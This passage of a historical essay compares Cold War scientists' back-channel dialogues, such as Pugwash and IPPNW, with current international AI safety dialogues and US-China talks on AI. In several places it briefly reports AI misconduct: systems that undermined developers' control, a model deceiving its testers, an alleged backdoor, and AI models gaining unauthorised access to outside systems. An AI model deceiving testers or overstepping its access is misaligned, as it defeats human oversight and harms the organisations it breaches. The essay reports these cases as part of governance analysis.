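Relying on academies also made it harder to find a host. When the 1990 conference ended, nobody had offered to hold the next one. West Germany had no national academy, and by the time its scientific organisations had agreed on who would issue the invitations and who would pay, it was too late for 1991. The 1991 conference was held in Cambridge, England, and the 1992 conference in Heidelberg. The Amaldi Conferences continued even though the end of the Cold War had removed their original purpose, and there had been eighteen by 2010.

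### The physicians' movement

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) chose to work publicly from the start. Two cardiologists, Bernard Lown of Harvard and Evgeny Chazov of Moscow, founded it with four colleagues in Geneva in December 1980. Doctors joined through national organisations, and by 1985 it had about 135,000 members in some forty countries. Its members told the public what a nuclear war would do to people and hospitals, and why doctors could do almost nothing for the survivors. In 1982 American and Soviet doctors discussed this on Soviet national television for about an hour.

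Soviet doctors could say these things without criticising their government, and American doctors without conceding anything to Moscow, so IPPNW needed closed sessions less than Pugwash did. The physicians supplied the kind of facts that Rotblat wanted for the mass movements, and did so far more energetically than Pugwash, partly because they were a mass movement themselves.

As IPPNW grew, its physicians found it harder to restrict themselves to medical facts. Medical training qualifies doctors to describe burns, but not to judge which treaty would prevent them. By 1985 IPPNW was calling for a halt to nuclear tests. The Soviet government had begun a moratorium that August and the United States had refused to join it, so the physicians' main demand required only the United States to change its policy.

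The Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded IPPNW the Peace Prize that autumn for spreading authoritative information about the consequences of nuclear war. Critics pointed out that Chazov had signed a 1973 letter condemning the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had himself won the Peace Prize in 1975 and was now living in internal exile in Gorky. Chazov was a member of the Communist Party's Central Committee and had been Brezhnev's doctor. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, protested against the award, and reporters in Oslo questioned Chazov about Sakharov.

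Chazov's critics were justified, and they raised a fair question about an organisation that spoke of saving lives but avoided discussing Soviet repression. Their criticism did not make IPPNW's medical claims less accurate. Chazov's position explains much of what IPPNW achieved in the Soviet Union, since an ordinary cardiologist could hardly have arranged an uncensored television discussion. Pugwash had Soviet participants with similar connections, but few newspaper readers had heard of them, while IPPNW's public success exposed its leaders to much closer scrutiny.

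IPPNW is still an advocacy organisation. In 2007 its Australian branch launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which helped bring about a United Nations treaty banning the weapons and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. The campaign persuaded many governments, but the nuclear-armed states have stayed out of the treaty, which is a fairly typical result for public advocacy.

### Which talks survived a crisis

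Rotblat wrote that the study group "terminated abruptly" over Vietnam, and its work was certainly interrupted. The historical note in the guide to the committee's files mentions a meeting in Moscow on 29 March 1965, but the list of folders contradicts this. On that date the organisers were still writing to the American participants about preparatory sessions, one of which took place on 25 April. In June only Doty and one colleague went to Moscow, and the full meeting may never have happened. By December 1967 Doty was telling his hosts that he regretted three years of little contact.

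But the group did not end. It met in Moscow that month, when the United States had about half a million troops in Vietnam, and again in 1969, 1970, 1972 and 1974. It met for the last time in August 1975, nearly four months after the fall of Saigon. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences says the Ford grant then expired, and Kubbig also dates the project's end to 1975. Rotblat apparently remembered a long pause as a collapse. He was also wrong to suggest that only a completely informal body could discuss Vietnam.

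A weaker version of his claim is defensible. According to the historical note, the Americans used Pugwash for several years as the natural alternative because Soviet scientists could take part in it more easily. The December 1967 meeting was officially held under the auspices of the Soviet Pugwash group, and the 1969 meeting came a day after a Pugwash conference in Sochi. Pugwash's looser format seems to have protected the more official talks. The two groups are therefore not independent cases, since one survived partly with the other's help.

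Closeness to governments may not have caused the pause either. Dartmouth, which was then less official than the study group, held no conferences between July 1964 and January 1969. But both were bilateral. If Soviet scientists did not want to be seen negotiating with Americans during the bombing, a bilateral meeting could not go ahead, while Pugwash could invite both sides to Italy or Sweden along with people from twenty other countries. Yet a bilateral meeting could survive a short crisis. The third Dartmouth Conference, held in Massachusetts from 21 to 27 October 1962, continued through almost all of the Cuban missile crisis.

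On Afghanistan, Rotblat wrote in 1981 that Pugwash was "perhaps the only group to keep the debate going". He had a point about formal bodies, since the National Academy of Sciences had suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy in early 1980 to protest Sakharov's exile. But the National Academy also created CISAC that year, and CISAC's delegation was in Moscow in June 1981, a few weeks after Rotblat presented his paper and while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

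CISAC faced a harder test in November 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out of the official talks on missiles in Europe. The two groups of scientists had met in Moscow in October, and they met again in Washington the following May, before the governments had resumed negotiations. CISAC kept officials fully informed, and this closeness to the government may have helped the meetings continue, because a government that has broken off negotiations can use unofficial contacts it already trusts. CISAC's record is less reassuring about sudden shocks, since its meetings began only after the worst of the reaction to Afghanistan had passed.

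After Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and official contacts broke down, the organisers of the Dartmouth Conference obtained high-level support from the US and Russian governments and revived the main conference. The next year, participants published joint recommendations, which included reviving official commissions that Washington had suspended. Pugwash, by comparison, went eight years without a conference, a period that included the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although its Council kept working and smaller meetings continued.

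| Body and first meeting | Participants | Closeness to governments | Publicity | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, 1957 | Invited individuals from many countries | Varied by country and period | Closed sessions, public statements | Active |
| Dartmouth, 1960 | Prominent Americans and Soviets, later more specialists | Loose at first, close by 1969 | Off the record, some recommendations after 2014 | Main conference stopped after 1990, resumed in 2014 |
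| Study group, 1964 | Small American and Soviet teams | Very close | Off the record | Ended in 1975 with its grant |
| IPPNW, 1980 | Doctors in national organisations | Close in Moscow, distant in Washington | Public campaigns | Active |
| CISAC's Soviet talks, 1981 | Committees of two academies | Close, officials informed | No joint texts, separate American reports | Twelve meetings by 1988 |
| Amaldi, 1988 | Academy members and experts, as individuals | Indirect | Almost none at first, later published papers | Eighteen conferences by 2010 |

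The study group and CISAC continued through serious crises, so talks close to governments do not always break down in one. But the six cases do not show that such talks always survive, or that private bodies last longer than public ones. The six differed in size, funding, subject and period as well as in publicity, and all of them lasted long enough to leave a record. The groups that Rotblat said had foundered might have supported his argument, but he did not name them, so nobody can check.

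Some people also appear in more than one of these cases. Doty attended Pugwash conferences, led the study group, worked with CISAC, ran Dartmouth's task force on arms control and took part in the Amaldi Conference of 1990. When one forum stopped meeting, he could often use another, so contact between the two countries' scientists may have depended more on people like him than on any organisation's rules.

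## What AI scientists' dialogues keep private and what they publish

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, works in several forums at once, much as Doty did. He helped found a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western AI researchers, signs the public statements that come out of them, and chairs an international report on AI safety that governments commissioned. He is a broker, an advocate and an assessor, someone who reports what the evidence shows without proposing a deal or a policy.

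AI scientists have spread these jobs over several organisations, which differ a good deal in what they let outsiders learn.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) closely resemble the early Pugwash conferences in that a few dozen people talk in private for two to four days and then sign a statement. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu.

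They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and published their statement on the eve of the British government's AI Safety Summit. Russell's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), was one of the partners. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the text, which is short and demanding. The nineteen signatories wanted:

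- governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies;
- independent auditors to check the developers of the most advanced models;
- clear "red lines", with the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, and of all its copies;
- leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety.

They did not explain why a third was the right share.

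The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, runs the dialogues. It began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Much of its known money comes from American philanthropy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, and Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* records two from Open Philanthropy that total $1,167,513. The Chinese co-hosts may also have paid some of the costs. Sceptics in Beijing could object to these grants as American sceptics objected to Eaton's funding of Pugwash, though a foundation that publishes its grants is easier to defend than a host who, like Eaton, telephones reporters.

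| Meeting | Hosts and partners | Main subject | Officials the scientists met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | CHAI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Audits, registration and safety spending | None reported |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines | Senior Chinese officials |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Safety as a global public good | A group of policymakers |
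| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems | Senior Chinese officials |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Attacks by non-state actors | None reported |

In Beijing the scientists spelled out the red lines they had asked for at Ditchley. They said nobody should develop AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or conduct cyberattacks. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they justified these limits by pointing to the Cold War, when "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe." Historians of Pugwash are less sure how much scientists contributed to that, although the signatories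 also credited governments.

The next day they took the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but did not name them, so outsiders cannot ask what they meant. Like the polite replies to the Lac Beauport papers, the reported enthusiasm does not show that anyone acted on the proposal.

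The Venice meeting was about enforcement. Participants discussed early warning thresholds, verification and the national institutes that test AI models. They proposed international agreements for AI emergencies, and a framework in which developers would have to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the version of the statement printed in Noema, the magazine of the meeting's co-host, the Berggruen Institute, includes the idea that states could enforce common standards by closing their markets to anyone who ignored them. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the scientists on the second day with a group of policymakers and also signed the statement.

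Futurism, a technology news site, found the Venice statement strong on remedies but "relatively vague" about what the risks were and how they might come about, though it thought the recommendations were probably good. The criticism is fair if the statement is read alone. The signatories could reply that they had listed the dangerous capabilities in Beijing six months earlier and were building on that list, but a reader who sees one statement in the news is unlikely to look up the previous one.

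The Shanghai statement of July 2025 answered the objection better. The signatories gave examples of AI systems that had already undermined their developers' attempts to control them. On the basis of these examples, they demanded stricter safety tests before and after release, red lines that an international body could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories later presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

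One recorded contact with a Chinese leader in those days took place on 24 July, when Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, met the British-Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed the statement. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes the meeting as a reception for guests of the World AI Conference, so it is unclear whether it was one of the meetings IDAIS had in mind. The aisafetychina newsletter's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton also discussed AI safety in private meetings during the trip. The newsletter comes from Concordia AI, whose chief executive, Brian Tse, also signed the statement.

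### The London statement in two languages

When the dialogue met at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, its subject had moved from loss of control over AI to misuse by people. The signatories predicted that within a year criminals, terrorists and even lone individuals would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds above which a developer would have to test a model before release and might have to delay it. They wanted a legal compact to set these requirements because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. They also wanted trusted defenders to get early access to new models so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Their priorities for biology included mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

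Terrorists' use of AI was a suitable subject for a group drawn from rival countries, because American and Chinese scientists can both call it a common threat without criticising either government. The signatories said the United States and China had a special responsibility to coordinate, but did not ask either state to refrain from using AI in its own cyberattacks. Calogero had warned of such omissions in consensus texts, but this omission favours governments in general rather than one side.

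Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the English original followed by the official Chinese translation, and their figures differ. In English, the signatories warned that trillions of dollars and millions of lives were at stake. The Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which looks like a translation error.

A difference in the footnote on "non-state actors" matters more. The English version covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, while the Chinese version covers actors "without government authorisation". A private hacking group that works for a government would arguably fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. Gottstein had noticed the same kind of difference in the phrase "non-use of force". Most readers, and possibly some signatories,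 will see only one version.

### Who signs and who only attends

IDAIS publishes its signatories' names, its session topics and the agreed text. Its public account does not attribute any remark in the discussions to anyone, or set out a rule about confidentiality or about whom the participants speak for. It also omits the disagreements that a discussion had clarified, which Peierls and Schaerf thought most useful. Readers learn that the scientists in Venice discussed verification, but not whether the Chinese and the Americans saw different obstacles to it.

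Listing individual signatures evidently lets someone take part in a dialogue without endorsing the result, and lets outsiders notice. This is a clear advantage over the Vienna Declaration, whose printed text concealed an abstention. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent people at the Shanghai dialogue, which his laboratory co-hosted, but he is not among the thirty-two signatories. Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the founders, is not on the Venice list, although IDAIS reports that he attended. There may be a mundane explanation in both cases, such as an early flight or an omission from the web page.

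It is less clear that people sign only for themselves. Most names are listed with a post, and some of the posts are official. A deputy head of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice, as did the director of the country's AI safety institute. Karine Perset, who works on AI policy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, signed at Ditchley. CHAI published her name without an employer, but IDAIS gives her title. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has signed three times, each time without a title.

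Company scientists have signed as well. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese developers, signed the Beijing red lines, and Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Critics can object that the people who build the dangerous systems are helping to write the rules for them. Supporters can answer that a red line means more when somebody who might cross it has accepted it. Both arguments are hard to assess without knowing whether any of these companies changed its plans, which a personal signature does not oblige a company to do.

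Four of the thirty-one people who signed the Venice statement were staff of the Safe AI Forum, which had convened the meeting, and three of its staff signed in Shanghai. This makes it harder for the forum to act as a neutral convener, because anyone who opposes the audits, red lines and market penalties its staff have endorsed has reason to wonder how welcome they would be at the next meeting. Calogero had the same worry about Pugwash's public stands.

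The accounts of the five meetings also suggest that the dialogues have better access to the Chinese government than to the American one. They mention meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but no comparable meeting with the American administration. In the early 1960s, Pugwash at least had Wiesner in the White House.

### Talks that publish less

Other unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese are more private, though some publish more than one might expect. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American organisation, and the China-U.S. Green Fund brought former officials and experts to Beijing for four days for their eighth Track II dialogue on the digital economy, where semiconductors were among the subjects. The discussions were off the record, but at the end the two delegations issued a joint text, the National Committee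 on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), with a full list of their members.

This is close to Pugwash practice, in that outsiders know who attended and what the group agreed, but not who argued for what. It differs from CISAC, whose members met their Soviet counterparts without issuing any joint text. Former officials can put their names to a consensus agreement because their signatures no longer bind anyone. They also still know whom to contact in government, which is presumably why the organisers want them.

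A trilateral dialogue run by INHR and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, separates the text from the participants more carefully. Its working group on AI and biotechnology published recommendations in 2025, with a note explaining that members had taken part in their individual capacities and that the recommendations "do not necessarily reflect the views of all participants" (INHR/CNAS, 2025). A participant can therefore disown any sentence without leaving the dialogue. But a government reading the recommendations cannot tell whether the other side's experts accept a particular proposal, whereas the black boxes of 1962 were valuable mainly because governments could tell that experts on both sides accepted them.

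Some organisers publish only a summary. The Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and the rule of law, had more than 140 participants when it met in London in December 2025. It held a closed-door session on which AI risks are unacceptable, and the organisers later released the session's main insights as The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

Other contacts leave almost no public record. In March 2026, a month before the London dialogue, Fynn Heide, who heads the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with Yao and his colleagues. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the visit in one sentence and a photograph. The two sides may have prepared the London text there, much as Pugwash's leaders preferred to settle delicate business in person, but they may just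 as well have exchanged research.

### The Rome Declaration

Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders took a much more public approach in July 2026. More than 200 people attended the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026). The Vatican hosted them for two days of panels and working groups at Castel Gandolfo, the Pope's summer residence. On 16 July they launched and signed a declaration at Rome's city hall on the Capitoline Hill. Pugwash had followed the same sequence in 1958, meeting at Kitzbühel before presenting its declaration in Vienna.

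Pugwash helped to organise the assembly but did not start it. In its press release *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the physicians' movement IPPNW named itself and the Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War as the initiators. Pugwash had co-hosted the Nobel Laureates Assembly's first meeting, in Chicago in July 2025, with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and others.

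The Chicago panels were off the record, and their subjects included AI in nuclear command systems, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). In *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), Pugwash called itself "an organizing partner" of the 2026 assembly. Pugwash's secretary general, the physicist Karen Hallberg, gave a keynote on the first day, and a photograph shows her with seven other Pugwash participants. British Pugwash posted the declaration on its website with a link for anyone who wanted to sign it.

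The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) ends with the best-known line of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. The declaration's supporters hold that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and they want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. They also call for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development. They believe no organisation should let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement unless people can monitor and halt the process. They also want negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within a fixed time.

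It is hard to say exactly who supports these demands. The heading attributes the declaration to the participants, who numbered more than 200. Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, counted over a dozen Nobel laureates who signed it on the Capitoline Hill. Juan Manuel Santos and Denis Mukwege, Peace Prize winners whose signatures The Elders announced, were presumably among them. People who had not attended the assembly also signed through the online link.

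Anyone who signs the text endorses all of it. An officer who would never let a computer launch a missile, but who believes in nuclear deterrence, cannot sign without rejecting deterrence. The publicity shows how differently people read the text. IPPNW put the abolition of nuclear weapons in its headline and AI after it, while *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) put AI first.

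Some of the best arguments against the slowdown came from a meeting Pugwash itself held in Rome on 13 July, the day before the assembly opened. Twenty specialists from computer science, physics, law, geopolitics and industry discussed AI and nuclear weapons. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) summarises their conclusions as a range of views, not a consensus or a policy. They thought future rules should concentrate on military uses of AI "rather than attempting to regulate all AI development", and doubted that a single treaty or institution would be enough.

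Three days later, Pugwash was a partner in an assembly that called for slowing all frontier development. The two positions are partly compatible, since the workshop participants also accepted binding bans on particular uses and agreed that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pugwash Council did not issue the Rome Declaration, so by Pugwash's own rule it is not a Pugwash statement, but newspaper readers who see Pugwash among the organisers are unlikely to know that.

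The American government also objects to anything that slows developers down. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The signatories address this objection by asking for a "coordinated" slowdown with shared verification, so that no country would have to slow down alone. The declaration leaves open the technical question of whether anyone can verify such a slowdown.

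### Panels that assess the evidence

The Rome signatories also supported the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Members of such a panel assess what researchers know and publish their findings. Unlike participants in a dialogue, they do not carry offers between governments or look for a position both sides could accept, so they have less need for closed sessions for trying out concessions.

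The report that Bengio chairs works in a similar way. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit asked for it, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) stress in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these experts had full discretion over the content. A critic could still ask whether Bengio, who signs calls for red lines, can lead a neutral assessment. The number of contributors partly answers this concern, as does readers' ability to check the evidence, which they cannot do with a private conversation.

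Singapore's government invited scientists to an exchange on AI safety, something between an assessment and a negotiation, in April 2025 and again in May 2026. The result, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), lists the research problems that the participants considered most urgent, which scientists from rival states can agree on more easily than on what to forbid.

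Governments may not share the scientists' priorities. The United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

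### The official dialogue between Washington and Beijing

While scientists were issuing statements, the American and Chinese governments also began to talk about AI. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little followed. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

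Scientists had signed a statement about the same danger in London a month earlier. As with the black boxes and Khrushchev's letter, the order of events makes influence possible. A simpler explanation is that the scientists and the officials may both have been responding to the news that Anthropic had recently withheld a powerful model, Mythos, from public release so that hackers could not exploit it.

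China and the United States held their first official exchange on AI in September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which took place in the US. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September but gave no details of the discussion, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In May, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua, had suggested keeping difficult subjects such as exports of advanced chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere, which is harder to do when the dialogue is part of the trade talks.

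Trump and Xi then met at the White House. They agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and set the next round of talks for November, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). The scientists in Venice had asked for emergency agreements two years earlier, but hotlines are an old idea and the officials could have thought of one without them.

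On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which had held its own off-the-record talks in Beijing a year earlier. He said he expected the two sides to advance their dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred term, and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They would do so at the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

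## How far the Pugwash experience applies to AI scientists

Before Washington and Beijing resumed official talks, several writers had called for an AI version of Pugwash, though they did not all want the same thing. In *AI's Pugwash Moment* (2023), Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé proposed a movement of scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent. Slaughter had directed policy planning at the US State Department, and Chehadé had run ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses. They thought plenty of plans for governing AI already existed, so the movement would mostly connect people, settle on measures and persuade others to adopt them. They wanted a broad agreement and did not mention closed sessions.

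The next year, in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, Chehadé (2024) called for something much closer to the 1957 conference. He wanted no more than two dozen scientists, chosen from all the main countries that develop advanced AI and shielded from commercial and geopolitical pressure. His model participant was Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google so that he could speak freely. The scientists would write a set of rules, which companies would adopt voluntarily and governments would enforce only when necessary. A group that small could easily meet in private, but its purpose would be to produce a public rulebook.

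*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls for "venues that foster open dialogue" between experts from many disciplines and cites Pugwash as a famous example. "Open" probably means frank here, since Pugwash did not open its working sessions to the public.

The clearest case for a private channel comes from people who study or run unofficial talks. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) wrote *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers that draws on Pugwash more than on any other precedent. They recommend the Chatham House Rule and suggest that organisers consider publishing a summary afterwards. They expect much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions. Fynn Heide now heads the Safe AI Forum, so the guide may reflect some of the thinking behind its dialogues. In *Beijing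 and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wants safe venues, online or in third countries, where researchers can disagree without endangering their reputations, employers or chances of travelling again.

Some proponents credit Pugwash with more than historians can prove. Chehadé wrote that it laid the foundations for treaties that saved the world from annihilation, and Noema called it influential in the test-ban, non-proliferation and missile defence treaties and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. An AI version would be worth trying even if Pugwash achieved less than this, because meetings cost little. But the treaties also depended heavily on governments, so an AI version can't be counted on to produce similar ones.

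### Whose interests the participants have

Pugwash asked its participants to speak as individuals, mainly so that they would not speak for governments. Many AI scientists also work for companies with products to sell. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list of participants, lists Tang Jie as both chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and a professor at Tsinghua. When he comments on a proposed rule, a listener may not know whether his view reflects the science, his company's interests or his government's wishes.

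The physicists were not fully independent either, but American physicists at Pugwash did not usually compete with each other for customers. A researcher from Anthropic might hesitate to admit a flaw in front of someone from OpenAI, even with no Chinese participants or reporters present. This weakens the argument that privacy makes people candid, because a private meeting can still include competitors. Companies may also favour rules that would hurt their rivals more than themselves.

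Chehadé would invite only people without commercial interests. But the people who know most about the newest models often work for the companies that build them, and someone who leaves a company gradually loses that knowledge. Gottstein and Matz considered a similar problem in nuclear weapons and space technology, where nearly all the experts worked for governments. They wanted academies to set up committees of independent scientists who knew enough to check the government experts' work. For AI, such committees would need access to unreleased models, which companies would have to grant or governments would have to require.

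Gottstein and Matz also suggested rules to keep people with close industrial ties off official advisory commissions. Such rules suit a panel that assesses evidence better than a dialogue that hopes to change what companies do. Company scientists can also make a warning more credible, since the warning may hurt their own business. The Center for American Progress argued that policymakers in both countries should take notice when people who build the most advanced models sign a letter about the risks. Organisers could publish each participant's employer, funding and shareholdings without revealing anything about the discussion.

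### What governments cannot learn officially

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to act. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* makes a similar point and adds that both governments are still recruiting experts to work with their leading developers. In the nuclear case, governments owned the weapons, and by 1981 most Pugwash participants were falling behind on the technical details. AI scientists therefore have more to tell governments than most of the physicists did.

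A government can question its own country's companies without a foreign dialogue, but it has more trouble finding out what researchers in the rival country have seen and whether they believe what their government says. It has good reason to want to know because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out, someone can misuse a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

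In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass described how unofficial talks can help, drawing on the seven-year dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua on AI and national security. Edelman, a former official, said that people in government lack the time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of every question. He said outsiders can explore ideas for them while governments keep "total deniability". Hass said some meetings had seemed to make no progress before the talks suddenly became more productive. Both men were describing their own project, and neither named a policy that had come out of it.

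Hass called the first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts and exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks. If governments follow this advice, their delegations will do some of the work that scientists now do unofficially. Scientists could still discuss the excluded subjects, and could keep meeting if the official talks broke down.

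AI scientists need less help getting in touch than the founders of Pugwash did. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do, although Americans without foreign co-authors do most of the research on AI safety. A closed dialogue adds little if participants only discuss work they could publish together. It is more valuable for discussing companies' unpublished results, which are also the hardest to share.

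Telling people about a danger can also backfire. Guest and colleagues report that hearing about catastrophic risks has sometimes made listeners want their own group to develop powerful AI faster.

### Secrets, laws and proof

The scientists who proposed the black boxes in 1962 could discuss earthquakes without explaining how to build a bomb. Safety is harder to separate from capability in AI. A researcher who explains why a model deceived its testers may have to reveal how the company trained it. Guest and colleagues fear that sharing such details would speed up development, spread it to more people and discourage employers from sending staff. They suggest that organisers ban technical specifics and concentrate on concepts. This would reduce the risk, but it would also exclude much of the knowledge that makes company scientists worth inviting.

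Trade secrets give AI scientists a legal reason for privacy, but export controls and competition law can be reasons for openness. A company can lose a trade secret if its employees disclose it without proper safeguards, and the Chatham House Rule lets listeners use what they learn. American export rules can treat a conversation with a foreign citizen about controlled technology as an export, but they generally exempt information that is already public. An American could therefore be legally safer publishing a finding than telling it privately to a Chinese colleague. Competition authorities usually object less to rivals who compare safety tests than to rivals who agree to delay their products. If rivals privately agree to a delay, the agreement may look like a cartel even if they are sincerely worried about safety.

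Political suspicion makes researchers cautious even when sharing is legal. Xiao reports that Americans debated whether Chinese companies had copied capabilities from leading American models, and that Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Meanwhile, a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. A researcher who described a flaw in a model to a foreign colleague might give the colleague's government an argument for a ban.

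Participants may also struggle to prove what they tell each other. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of inspectors under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, who measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 because the two looked the same from outside. Experts from both sides could check the measurement. There is no comparable way to show that an AI model will behave safely, so AI scientists who agreed on a rule would find it harder to offer governments a way to enforce it than the scientists who made the black-box proposal did.

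### The public's claim to know

Private companies lead the development of AI, and the public cannot vote out their managers as it could the democratic governments that built nuclear weapons. Edelman noted that "intergovernmental" talks usually exclude companies and civil society, although no state has a monopoly on AI. If scientists from those companies also meet in private, the public is excluded from both discussions.

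AI experiments have already harmed outsiders who knew nothing about them. In October 2026 hundreds of scientists published an open letter after AI models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face and several government websites. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) counts around 400 signatories from 34 countries, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories wanted an international body to set standards for containing dangerous models and keep a registry of serious security incidents. In UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh compares the proposal to the independent investigation of air accidents, which lets the industry learn from its mistakes.

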